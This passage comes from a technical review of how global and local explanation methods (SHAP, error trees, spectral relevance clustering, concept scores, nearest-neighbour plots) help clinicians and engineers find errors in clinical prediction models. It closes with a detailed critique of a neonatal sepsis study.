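| Same direction in SHAP, top five inputs | 86% | 75% |
| Same direction in SHAP, all inputs | 58% | 41% |

The methods usually agreed on the direction of the leading input but rarely on the second. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because vital signs change together and two different lists of inputs can point to the same illness. SHAP gave consistent overall rankings when the researchers reran the same type of model, while deep Taylor decomposition was the least consistent.

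For the adults, the hospital's warning system had recorded which measurement set off each alert, so the researchers could compare it with the top input in the explanation. The two matched in 48% of cases for SHAP on the trees, 69% for SHAP on the network and 73% for deep Taylor decomposition. When the researchers left out patients whose top input was administrative, such as length of stay, the match rate rose to between 75% and 80%. A mismatch does not prove that the explanation was inaccurate, because the tree model may have relied on length of stay, in which case SHAP described it correctly.

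The patient-level comparisons used only correct predictions, so they don't show whether explanations become less stable when the model is wrong. Knowing this would have been more useful for finding misclassifications.

Later work gives little reason for more confidence. In *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (2024), Brankovic, Cook and colleagues concluded that the explanations they compared were not trustworthy enough to guide treatment, though they might help with troubleshooting a model. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) compared the models within an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. On data from the Framingham heart study, the two blood pressure readings were the most important inputs to one model but ranked at the bottom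 for some of the others. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* cites similar findings from intensive care, where SHAP rankings for models that predict death often conflicted with each other and with medical knowledge.

Clinicians may mind conflicting explanations less than researchers do. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) reports interviews with 14 intensive care doctors and nurses, who saw two methods give different reasons for the same alert. They were mostly concerned with whether the alert was accurate, and some pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same clinical decision. But the researchers had deliberately chosen correct alerts. Conflicting reasons could be more of a problem when nobody knows yet whether an alert is correct.

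### What clinicians asked for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed six clinicians from intensive care and four from emergency medicine at a children's hospital in Toronto. Half were senior and half were in training. The researchers asked them to imagine an unexpected result. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest they had not suspected, and the emergency clinicians imagined a high-risk score for a patient who looked generally well.

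The clinicians wanted to know which inputs had produced the result, so that they could compare the basis for the result with their own judgement, especially when the two differed. They wanted this for the individual patient and for patients in general. They also asked what information about the patient the model lacked, how certain the prediction was, and which changes over time had led to it. They would accept a less accurate model if they understood why it performed poorly in some situations.

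The clinicians were less interested in similar patients and counterfactuals, the other two families of explanation. Similar patients seemed useful for diagnosis, but not when there were only minutes to act, and some clinicians wanted to see them mainly to learn which treatments had worked. Tonekaboni and colleagues also judged counterfactuals uninformative under such time pressure. A review meeting has more time than an emergency department, so these preferences are a poor guide to what a review team should use.

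The sample was small, and most of the clinicians already knew about machine learning. Brown and colleagues later asked 39 nurses and physicians to rate attributions, counterfactuals and if–then rules on five synthetic patients. Attributions were rated highest, but the differences were modest. On a scale from −2 to +2, participants' average agreement that the explanation increased their trust in the prediction was 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Eighteen of the 39 wanted to see more than one type of explanation together.

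Both studies recorded what clinicians wanted or felt, not whether they could tell a wrong prediction from a right one. In Brown and colleagues' study, an expert had confirmed that all five patients looked high risk, as the model predicted, so participants had no false alarms to catch. An explanation that raises trust in every prediction would have scored well, even though it makes over-reliance more likely.

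## Combining the two, from single errors to patterns and back

Reviewers can start with either global or local explanations and use one to guide their review of the other. If they start with global explanations, they first check the model's overall logic, as in Güzey and colleagues' method for preterm infants. If the model passes, clinicians then review individual predictions and contest those that seem wrong.

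The global check also helps reviewers choose which patients to look at. If they have found the asthma effect in an additive model, engineers can set the asthma term to zero, rerun the model and list every patient whose class changes. Clinicians can read those patients' records first, because the asthma term decided how the model classified them.

Working upwards, the team starts with patients the model got wrong:

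1. Collect the misclassified patients, along with correctly classified ones for comparison.
2. Compute a local explanation for each patient.
3. Group patients whose explanations are similar.
4. Read the records in each group and look for a shared cause.
5. Test the suspected cause on new cases.

The last step is necessary because a team that has found a pattern in 20 patients can't use the same 20 to confirm it.

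Many research teams already compute the explanations needed to move from single errors to patterns and back. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, researchers in that field now routinely report SHAP values for single patients and for the whole model. The review says such explanations help teams discuss cases and detect implausible behaviour, but warns that they can be unstable.

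### A fault that takes both views

An invented example shows why combining the two views might find more than either alone. A model predicts which patients on hospital wards will deteriorate, and in the test set it misses 20 who did. The global curve for breathing rate shows low risk between 12 and 18 breaths a minute and higher risk on either side, as it should. In the local explanation for one missed patient, a normal breathing rate of 16 lowers the predicted risk more than any other feature. A reviewer would have no reason to object to either explanation on its own.

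The team then counts how often breathing rate lowers the predicted risk more than any other feature. It does so for 20% of all the patients whom the model put at low risk, so one would expect about four of the 20 missed patients, but the team finds 15. All 15 have a recorded rate of exactly 16, and 13 of them were on the same ward. A nurse on the review team knows that staff there often enter 16 without counting, so the model's use of breathing rate was reasonable but the recorded values were wrong.

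The excess could also arise without careless entries. Deteriorating patients usually have some abnormal readings, and the model will tend to miss patients whose breathing happened to be normal. To find out, staff could count the breaths of new patients on that ward, and engineers could run the model on both the entered and the counted rates. If the counted rates move patients who later deteriorate into the high-risk class, the careless entries were causing errors.

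### Grouping patients who share an explanation

Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, built software for this kind of search while working for a year with a doctor and a machine-learning expert at NYU Langone Medical Center. The hospital wanted to know early which emergency patients it would admit, because preparing a bed takes about two hours. The models predicted admission from the medicines that doctors had ordered for each patient. The best model, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.80 on 4,784 test patients.

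To explain a prediction, the software deletes the medicine with the largest effect on the score, then the next, until the predicted class changes. The deleted medicines are the explanation, and patients with the same explanation form a group. The reviewers then work through three linked screens:

- **Outcomes.** The spread of the model's scores, with counts of true and false positives and negatives.
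- **Explanations.** One row for each group, with its size, its errors and its odds of admission compared with everyone else's.
- **Patients.** The full list of medicines for each patient in a chosen group, so that reviewers can compare those the model got right with those it got wrong.

In the largest group, the main explanation for the model's predictions was sodium chloride, given as an intravenous drip, and the model misclassified many of these patients. Doctors mostly use a drip to support other treatment, so it is a poor sign of how ill someone is. Another group with many errors had received a contrast medium for a scan. Doctors give it before they know what the scan will show, so receiving it doesn't distinguish patients with a serious finding from those without one. In both groups the model lacked information, so retraining it on the same inputs would not have helped.

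The team therefore obtained a larger set of 154,580 patients that included diagnoses. When they first left the diagnoses out, the best AUC fell to 0.68. The first screen showed many patients with exactly the same score, and the second showed that these 62,776 people, about half the test set, had no medicines on record. The model predicted that all of them would go home, but the hospital had admitted 11,394. The team suspected an error in data capture. Consistent with this, 18% of these patients were admitted, close to the 20% for all patients, so an empty medicine list barely helped predict admission. When the team excluded these patients, the AUC rose back to 0.80.

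Adding the diagnoses raised the AUC to 0.88, but almost all the explanations now consisted of diagnoses. Doctors decide whether to admit a patient at about the time they make the final diagnosis, so the model was mostly looking up a decision doctors had already made. The largest group had the diagnosis "Unspecified". Under an old policy, doctors could leave out the diagnosis if they admitted the patient, so the model had learned to associate a missing diagnosis with admission. Krause and colleagues judged the medicines-only model more useful, despite its lower AUC.

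This is a good example of a fault that doesn't show up in accuracy figures and even improves them. It is weaker evidence that the explanations were necessary, because a simple count of blank records would have revealed the missing medicines, and a clinician could have asked at the outset when doctors record the diagnosis. The software's designers also carried out the review themselves and did not compare it with a review that had no explanations.

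### What sets the errors apart

A team can also compare the misclassified patients with the rest, instead of grouping patients by explanation. Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues did this in three ways in *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival* (2023). Continuous renal replacement therapy is a gentle form of dialysis for patients too ill for the ordinary kind, and about half of the adults who start it do not survive. Their model uses 635 inputs to advise whether a patient should start. It had an AUC of 0.929 on the whole test set, but only 0.843 and 0.760 among treated patients at the two hospital systems. The other patients in the test set were untreated, all labelled "no", and probably easy to recognise.

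The researchers first ranked the inputs by SHAP value separately for true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Variation in the size of a patient's red blood cells over the previous days ranked first in every group except the false negatives. Because it led the ranking for both correct and incorrect recommendations to treat, seeing it at the top would not help a clinician tell them apart. Among the false negatives, patients who benefited from dialysis although the model advised against it, the leading input was the number of earlier courses of the treatment. Earlier courses raise the model's predicted chance of benefit, so it may underestimate the benefit for first-time patients, though the study did not test this.

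They then trained an error tree, a second model that predicts whether the first one is wrong. For each patient i, the target is:

eᵢ = 1 if the prediction differs from the label, and 0 if it matches

A decision tree learns to predict eᵢ from the patient's inputs. Each path through the tree is a short list of conditions, such as "input A above 5 and input B below 2". A path that ends in a high error rate describes a possible failure mode in terms a clinician can read. In the dialysis model, the maximum red cell size contributed most to the errors, followed by high levels of the antibiotic vancomycin. No other input near the top of the SHAP ranking was related to the leading inputs in the error tree. So the inputs that contribute most to a model's errors can differ from those that most influence its predictions.

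Finally, the researchers compared errors with correct predictions that had the same true label, one input at a time. After correction for multiple testing, 71 inputs differed between false negatives and true positives, and 52 between false positives and true negatives. Few of these inputs appeared in the error tree's worst path, so a review team would have three partly conflicting lists of suspect inputs. Zamanzadeh and colleagues treat the listed inputs as possible confounders that need more work. They suggest that red cell size may reflect a recent blood transfusion, which clinicians could check in the records, but they did not go on to test a cause on new patients. The error tree doesn't use the model's explanations, so it is one of the easier checks that joint review has to outperform.

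Attributing the model's loss to its input features connects explanations to errors more directly. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, for example as the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to compute Shapley values exactly for models made of decision trees. This method can divide up the loss instead of the prediction.

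The earlier example shows the difference. That model predicted a risk of 0.10 with neither finding, 0.30 with A, 0.20 with B and 0.60 with both. For a patient with both findings, the same averaging over orders gives:

| What the method divides | Finding A | Finding B | Total change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction | +0.30 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| The squared error, if the patient is healthy | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
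| The squared error, if the patient has the disease | −0.40 | −0.25 | −0.65 |

A positive figure in the last two rows means the input made the prediction worse. The figures add little for one patient, because the error already shows that the model overestimated the risk, but they become useful when engineers average them over many patients or plot them week by week. If an input that used to reduce the error starts to increase it, the hospital may have changed how it records that input.

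Lundberg and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take, using data on 147,000 procedures. They deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through, and the loss attributions for the room revealed the swap. The same method also found a real corruption in the data. But loss attribution can only be calculated once the outcome is known, so it can't flag a wrong prediction for a current patient.

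### Right answers that share a bad reason

A search that starts from errors misses patients whom the model classified correctly for a bad reason. To find them, a team has to group the explanations of all the model's predictions, right and wrong. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) do this with spectral relevance analysis in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Their software computes a heat map for every image in a class and groups similar maps by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities. Large gaps between the eigenvalues suggest that the model uses several distinct strategies. A person then looks at examples from each group to see what they have in common.

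The researchers tested the method on a public collection of 9,963 everyday photographs. The pictures that one model classed as horses fell into four groups. In one group, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, one of portrait pictures and one of landscape, it relied on a source tag in a corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers pasted one onto a picture of a car, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

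Their second finding is more relevant to joint review. Another model recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding that software adds at the edges of a picture to make it square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps from all 20 classes by hand, but the clustering revealed it. When they padded the pictures differently, the model's output changed considerably. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the analysis by feeding an intermediate result of the clustering into programs that draw a two-dimensional map, on which people can look for separate groups.

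The aeroplane case is good evidence that grouping explanations can reveal a fault that people miss when they view them one by one. But the software only forms the groups, so a person still has to recognise what the images in a group share and decide whether the model should rely on it. This is harder with scans than with photographs of horses.

### One measure for single cases and whole classes

Heat maps are hard to average because the same pixel may show a lung in one X-ray and a shoulder in the next. Concept-based explanations avoid this problem by measuring how much a model relies on something people can name, such as stripes. Engineers show the network images with and without the concept and find the direction in its internal values that best separates the two sets. An older method, TCAV, then calculates the share of images for which a small step in that direction would raise the score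 for a class. Because TCAV counts only whether the score rises or falls, a concept with a negligible effect can rate as highly as a decisive one.

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, combined TCAV with a heat-map method to measure the size of the effect for each image. In one simple version, the score is:

concept score = h(a) − h(a − λv)

Here a is the network's internal values for the image, v is the direction of the concept, λ is the amount of the concept to remove, and h gives the predicted probability of the class. Averaging the score over many images gives the global explanation, so reviewers can compare one case directly with the average for its class. The researchers tested the method on a network that sorted bars by orientation and ignored their colour. Colour was significant under TCAV in two of the network's three layers, while the new score stayed close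 to zero.

They also asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to look at 40 pictures and guess whether a model would label each one a zebra. The participants guessed correctly at the following rates:

| | No explanation | Global only | Global and local |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 pictures | 69% | 65% | 82% |
| Pictures the model got right | 66% | 66% | 84% |
| Pictures the model got wrong | 68% | 68% | 74% |

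Global explanations alone did not help, and adding local ones helped a good deal. But no group saw only local explanations, so they may account for the whole improvement. The gain was also smallest on the model's 11 errors, where it was not statistically significant. Schrouff and colleagues point out that the sample of errors was small and that some participants doubted whether the chosen concepts covered everything the model used. If a network relies on something nobody has named as a concept, every concept score can be near zero while the prediction is wrong.

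### Looking for a fault nobody has described

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the first premise of joint review, that the explanation shows the fault. They planted faults in models. In one set of hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone age. They did the same with a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a model was faulty, they added the artefact to images from other classes and checked that the model moved at least 85% of them to the class linked with the artefact. Sound models moved fewer than 10%.

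They then compared explanations from faulty and sound models, using four heat-map methods, TCAV, and a ranking of the training images that had most influenced a prediction. For the heat maps, they used a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 means weakly similar and above 0.75 means highly similar. On the hand X-rays with the tag, the results were as follows:

- **The image contains the tag and the model relies on it.** The heat maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marks only the tag, so someone who suspected the tag could confirm it.
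- **The image contains the tag but the model ignores it.** The heat maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal map. A reviewer could wrongly conclude that a sound model was faulty.
- **The image has no tag.** Three of the four methods gave maps for faulty and sound models that were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39), and the fourth gave similar ones (0.75).

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last comparison that the methods don't reveal an unknown artefact. On the researchers' own scale, though, most of the maps differed between faulty and sound models. The maps didn't visibly show the cause, which is unsurprising when the tag isn't in the picture. Blur was harder still to detect, and both the heat maps and TCAV did poorly even when the researchers knew it was there. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it can only detect an artefact that someone has defined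 as a concept.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible artefacts and not others. The median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), were:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
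|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Even without a warning, people who saw explanations were somewhat warier of the faulty model than people who saw none. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and only people who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the model. Influential training images made people equally lukewarm about sound and faulty models, so the images didn't help them tell the two apart.

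Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They also criticised the similarity scores because heat maps of pure noise can score nearly as well as perfect ones. In their experiment, a second model replaced the human reviewer. For each artefact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple computer-generated shapes. The second model learned from the explanations of 70 faulty and 70 sound models, then judged whether explanations from the remaining 60 came from a faulty model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

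With heat maps, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection of shapes and 99% to 100% on the other. Accuracy was lower with concept explanations, at 57% to 74%. On the second collection, heat maps revealed the fault in at least 98% of cases even when the image had no artefact and belonged to a class the fault did not involve. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would have alerted a person.

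The two experiments are compatible. The reply shows that a fault can leave traces throughout a model's explanations, so people's failure to notice it doesn't prove that the information is missing. But the second model was trained on 140 models whose condition was known, all with the same task and the same kind of artefact. A hospital reviewing one model has no such collection, and its reviewers don't know which artefact to look for.

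The experiment by Adebayo and colleagues is closer to a real review because people made the judgement, but they were judging dog breeds. A radiologist might see at once that a hospital tag has no bearing on bone age, and the researchers say that deciding whether a signal is spurious takes expert knowledge. The participants also did not group explanations, read records or run follow-up tests, so the result is stronger evidence about looking at explanations than about joint review as a whole.

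It does suggest that explanations are better for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. Once reviewers suspect a particular artefact, engineers can also test it without an explanation, by adding it to some images, removing it from others and rerunning the model. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to establish which of their models were faulty, and the car reclassified as a horse is an example of the same test on a single image. The test takes little work and its results are hard to dispute, but someone has to think of the artefact first.

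## A worked case, infection in preterm infants

Güzey and colleagues, computer engineers and neonatologists at Trakya University in Turkey, completed a joint review of this kind. They built two models that detect serious illness in preterm infants, checked the models' overall logic, and then looked for wrong predictions for individual infants.

The models are designed to detect two conditions. Late-onset sepsis is an infection, usually of the blood, that begins after the first few days of life. Necrotising enterocolitis is a disease in which part of the bowel becomes inflamed and may die. If a model misses either one, treatment may come too late. False alarms can also do harm by leading to long courses of antibiotics, which can cause resistant bacteria, fungal infections and even necrotising enterocolitis, as Bury, Leroux and colleagues (2021) explain in *Diagnosis of Neonatal Late-Onset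 Infection in Very Preterm Infant*.

Heart rate and oxygen readings often change before an infant looks ill, and there is good evidence that watching them helps. *Cardiorespiratory signatures of necrotizing enterocolitis* (Kausch, Vesoulis and colleagues, 2025) cites a randomised trial of 3,003 infants in which displaying a score based on heart rate patterns was associated with a 40% fall in sepsis-related deaths.

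### Forty-eight infants and two models

The Trakya dataset covered 48 infants, 24 with one of the two illnesses and 24 matched healthy controls. The recordings came from a pulse oximeter, a clip-on sensor that measures heart rate and blood oxygen saturation. The team used one-hour stretches from the morning and afternoon when nobody was handling the infant. The models also received each infant's sex, weight, gestational age (weeks of pregnancy completed at birth) and age since birth. The engineers removed birth weight and two other inputs that overlapped too much with the rest.

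They trained two models on 70% of the data and tested both on the rest. One was a random forest and the other was a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. The published results are percentages, which are consistent with a test set of 14 infants, seven ill and seven healthy. The table adds the inferred counts and the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them.

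| | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% (12 of 14; interval 57% to 98%) | 79% (11 of 14; 49% to 95%) |
| Sensitivity | 100% (7 of 7; 59% to 100%) | 100% (7 of 7; 59% to 100%) |
| Specificity | 71% (5 of 7; 29% to 96%) | 57% (4 of 7; 18% to 90%) |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The random forest classified only one more infant correctly than the other model. Neither model missed an ill infant in the test set, but a true sensitivity of 60% would still be compatible with that result. Every error in the test set was therefore a false alarm, so reviewing those infants could not show whether the method catches missed infections, which are the more dangerous mistake.

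Raising the threshold would have been a simpler way to remove one or two of the support vector machine's three false alarms, without missing any ill infants. Seven ill and seven healthy infants make 49 pairs, and an AUC of 0.96 means that the ill infant scored higher in 47 of them. With only two pairs in the wrong order, at most two healthy infants can have scored above the lowest-scoring ill one, so at least one of the three healthy infants flagged scored below every ill infant. Engineers would have to choose the threshold using other infants' data, but they wouldn't need an explanation to do it.

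### The check on the overall logic

The clinicians on the team set three questions for the review:

1. What is the overall decision logic of the models?
2. When a model gives a result for one infant, what were the measurements and true diagnoses of infants of similar maturity and sex?
3. Can a simple display show this?

To examine the models' overall logic, the engineers computed permutation importance and drew partial dependence plots. Both models depended most on the same three inputs: the cross-correlation of heart rate and oxygen saturation, weight, and the sample asymmetry of heart rate. Cross-correlation measures how closely the two signals rise and fall together. It tends to be high in infants whose breathing repeatedly pauses, because both signals then drop at once. Sample asymmetry compares how much the heart slows down with how much it speeds up. Predicted risk rose with both cross-correlation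 and asymmetry, as the clinicians expected.

Later evidence from a much larger group supports this part of the check. Kausch and colleagues analysed 3.4 million hours of recordings from 3,110 very small infants in four American intensive care units. Higher cross-correlation and a heart rate pattern with more slowing were associated with a higher risk of a sepsis or enterocolitis diagnosis within 24 hours. Mean heart rate was their only measure not significantly related to risk, and it is also the input for which the two Trakya models' curves differed.

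The two studies conflict on oxygen. In the Trakya models, predicted risk rose with mean oxygen saturation, although frequent drops in oxygen are a sign of both illnesses. Güzey and colleagues attribute this rise to oxygen support. But Kausch and colleagues found higher risk at lower saturation, and many infants in their units would have received oxygen too, so treatment may not be the whole explanation. With only 24 ill infants, the rise could be due to chance. It could also depend on the other variables in the models, since Kausch and colleagues examined each measure separately.

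The plots may even be mixed up. The caption labels one panel "hypoxia percentage", an input the team had removed. If the panel did show hypoxia (low oxygen), the rise in risk would be expected. But the text discusses mean saturation, so the caption is probably wrong. Either way, the input ranked low in both models. The team judged the models reliable and said that future versions should take the odd curve into account.

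The team should have examined the plots of weight more closely. At the same cross-correlation or asymmetry, both models gave heavier infants a lower risk, which the team found medically coherent. That pattern would make sense on a ward, because smaller infants fall ill more often. In Kausch and colleagues' study, the median birth weight was 750 grams for infants who had only sepsis and 1,040 grams for those who had neither illness.

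But in a dataset that balances ill and healthy infants by maturity, weight alone should be a weak predictor of illness. Suppose a light and a heavy infant have the same abnormal signal. Immaturity is a poorer explanation for the signal in the heavy infant, so that infant is more likely to be ill. If illness changes the signal by a similar amount at every weight, predicted risk in matched data should rise with weight for a given signal. A predicted risk that falls with weight could come from imperfect matching or chance, and it is easy to overlook because neonatologists know that lighter infants on wards are ill more often.

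### Why the clinicians preferred similar patients

The engineers first tried several standard local explanation methods for single infants. After seeing this preliminary analysis, the clinicians recommended comparing each infant's measurements with those of similar infants whose diagnosis they already knew.

A preterm infant's nervous system regulates the heart poorly, and infection makes this worse, so the same abnormal pattern can be a sign of immaturity or illness. A pattern that is ordinary in an infant born at 25 weeks may be alarming in one born at 31. An attribution would show that the pattern raised the predicted risk, but not whether healthy infants of the same maturity also have it. Neonatologists already judge infants against others of similar gestational age, age since birth, weight and sex, so the team used these four facts to define similarity. They call the result a "latent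 space", though the term more often means a set of hidden variables learned by a model, and theirs contains only recorded facts.

The Toronto clinicians whom Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed found similar patients less useful, mainly because they have no time to study them in an emergency. This difference shows how much the best explanation depends on the task. The best explanation may also depend on how engineers set up the alternatives. They could have given SHAP a similar context by limiting its reference patients to infants as mature as the one being assessed, so that each contribution would describe a departure from what is normal at that age. The Trakya clinicians' preference is a reason to try showing similar patients, but it is not evidence that doing so reveals more errors than attributions do.

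### Measuring how similar two infants are

To rank infants by similarity, the software has to combine differences in weeks, grams and days with a difference in sex. The team used the Gower distance, introduced by John Gower in 1971 for records that mix numbers and categories. In the form given by *Statistical Jump Model for Mixed-Type Data with Missing Data Imputation* (2024), the distance between patients a and b is:

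distance(a, b) = Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here dⱼ is the difference between the two patients on input j, and wⱼ is the weight given to that input. For a numeric input, dⱼ is the absolute difference between the two values divided by the input's range in the data. For a categorical input, it is 0 if the two patients match and 1 if they don't. The distance runs from 0 for identical records to 1 for records that differ as much as possible. In *Gower's Distance*, the manual for the software package the team used, van der Loo (2024) notes that Gower originally defined a similarity, which the package subtracts from 1 to get the distance.

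Güzey and colleagues gave gestational age, body weight and age since birth a weighting of 2 each and sex a weighting of 1, because immaturity has more effect on illness. The weightings add up to 7. Take an invented patient, a girl born at 27 weeks who weighs 900 grams and is 14 days old. Suppose the ranges in the data are 8 weeks, 1,200 grams and 40 days. Two candidates for comparison are:

| | Infant A | Difference (A) | Infant B | Difference (B) |
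|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestational age | 28 weeks | 1/8 = 0.125 | 27 weeks | 0 |
| Body weight | 1,080 g | 180/1,200 = 0.15 | 900 g | 0 |
| Age since birth | 22 days | 8/40 = 0.20 | 14 days | 0 |
| Sex | Girl | 0 | Boy | 1 |

Distance to A = (2 × 0.125 + 2 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.20 + 1 × 0) / 7 = 0.95/7 = 0.136

Distance to B = (2 × 0 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 7 = 1/7 = 0.143

Infant A ranks as more similar, even though B differs from the patient only in sex. This is a known weakness of the Gower distance, which *Unbiased mixed variables distance* (2024) describes as biased towards categories. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) reports simulations in which categories counted for much more than continuous measurements. This happens because two patients of different sex always get the maximum difference of 1, while two patients' weights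 rarely lie at opposite ends of the range.

The lower weighting for sex only partly corrects this. In the example, a difference in sex still counts as much as a four-week difference in gestational age, compared with eight weeks under equal weightings. Four weeks is a very large difference for a preterm infant. The clinicians chose the weightings to make maturity matter more than sex, and an engineer could have shown them how far the formula departs from that.

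Extreme values cause a similar problem. Adding one infant weighing 3,000 grams to the example data would double the range of body weight to 2,400 grams, so every difference in weight between the other infants would count half as much. The nearest neighbours could then change even though the data for those infants stayed the same.

### Three infants

The team picked three infants at random from the dataset. For each one, the software retrieved the ten most similar infants. Ten is about a fifth of the other infants in the dataset, so some of the ten may not have been very similar.

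The team then drew two plots for each infant. The horizontal axis shows Gower distance from that infant, and the vertical axis shows cross-correlation in one plot and sample asymmetry in the other. Each neighbour is a dot, coloured by its true diagnosis. They added a horizontal line by hand, roughly where the ill neighbours seemed to separate from the healthy ones. If the infant's dot lies on the healthy side, that suggests the infant is healthy, and the further the dot is from the line, the more confident a clinician might be.

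| | Random forest | Support vector machine | Reading of the plots | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Ill | Ill | Healthy | Healthy |
| Case 2 | Ill | Ill | Ill | Ill |
| Case 3 | Healthy | Ill | Healthy | Healthy |

The plots pointed to the correct class each time. In case 3, the disagreement between the two models would have warned a clinician anyway. Case 1 is more interesting because it shows that the plots can be right when both models are wrong. Both raised the same false alarm, so comparing them would not have revealed it. When the clinicians asked for neighbours, they were thinking of infants like this one, whose signals look abnormal against the whole dataset but ordinary for their maturity. Güzey and colleagues describe the result as a "technical proof of concept".

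It's hard to conclude much more from three cases. Tossing a coin for each infant would get all three right one time in eight, and three correct readings out of three are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 29%. The cases also included unusually many errors. If all three came from the test set, fewer than a fifth of random draws of three would include two or more infants whom at least one model got wrong.

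The researchers read the plots themselves and compared their readings with diagnoses they already had. Because the line between healthy and ill neighbours was drawn by hand, someone who knew the infant's diagnosis could have favoured a line that fit it without meaning to. Suppose the healthy neighbours have cross-correlations up to 0.22, the ill ones start at 0.30, and the infant in question has 0.26. Lines at 0.24 and 0.28 both separate the neighbours perfectly, but the first puts the infant on the ill side and the second on the healthy side. To avoid this bias, the team could have hidden the infant's diagnosis from the person drawing the line, or let a program place the line by a fixed rule.

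### A second classifier, read by eye

Apart from its graphics, the procedure is a simple classifier that finds the ten nearest patients, sets a cut-off on one measurement and assigns the new patient to a class. It uses inputs that the models already had, so it adds no new facts about the infant. It does add the clinicians' judgement that maturity should define the comparison, which a model trained on about 34 infants may well have failed to learn. That could make the procedure better than the models in some cases, but there is no reason to assume it does.

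Güzey and colleagues decided against turning the neighbourhood into an automatic prediction. They argued that its performance would depend on how the data was distributed around each patient and that it could mislead. A clinician reading the plot has the same problem, because the hand-drawn line will be in the wrong place if there are few infants near the patient or the neighbours are unusual.

The engineers could also have scored the classifier by removing each of the 48 infants in turn, letting a program set the cut-off from the ten nearest of the other 47, and counting how often the result was right. This would have taken minutes of computing and given the review's false-alarm rate, which is how often it casts doubt on a correct prediction.

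Whether the display helps depends on that rate. The random forest classified 12 of the 14 test infants correctly. If the plots are right 80% of the time, regardless of whether the model is, they would on average correct 1.6 of its two errors but contradict 2.4 of its 12 correct predictions. A clinician who always followed the plots would then get an average of 11.2 infants right, fewer than the model alone. The display would still be useful if the plots and the model were wrong about different infants and clinicians could tell which to believe, but only a test with clinicians who don't know the diagnoses could establish that. Software can also flag doubtful predictions by comparing them with the labels of similar patients, so the test would need to include an automatic flag too.

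The neighbours' labels are also uncertain. Bury and colleagues asked four neonatologists and a microbiologist to judge independently whether 48 very preterm infants, all treated with antibiotics for suspected late-onset sepsis, had really been infected. The experts' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.41, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. By majority vote, they considered 36 of the infants infected and 12 doubtful. Four international definitions classified between 13 and 46 of the same infants as infected.

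The majority vote did pick up a real difference, since 78% of the infants judged infected died or developed chronic lung disease, compared with 25% of the doubtful group. But if a quarter of the ill labels in a plot were doubtful, about one in every five ill neighbours would be a doubtful case, and moving a single dot can move the line. The Trakya team may have chosen clearer cases, and the labels of its healthy controls were probably more reliable.

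*Prematüre yenidoğanlarda makina öğrenmesi tabanlı geç başlangıçlı sepsis ve nekrotizan enterokolit tanı*, a Turkish thesis that appears to come from the same project, presents the method as a way for doctors to notice a model's wrong decisions. It predicts that this will make such models more reliable and more widely used. The prediction is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on how often doctors notice the model's errors and how often they reject its correct results.

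### From matched infants to a hospital ward

Half of the infants in the Trakya data were ill. Balancing the groups is sensible when training a model on so few patients, but it makes the models and the plots look more useful than they would be in daily practice. In Kausch and colleagues' units, a very small infant had a 0.25% baseline risk of a sepsis diagnosis in the next 24 hours.

If a hospital ran the random forest once a day, 25 of every 10,000 checks would precede a diagnosis of sepsis. With the same sensitivity and specificity as in the test set, the model would detect all 25 but also raise false alarms on 2,850 of the other 9,975 checks. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be right, compared with seven of nine in the test set. Even if the true specificity were 96%, the top of its confidence interval, only about 6% of alarms would be right. Clinicians would have to identify the few real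 infections among a much higher proportion of false alarms than in the test set.

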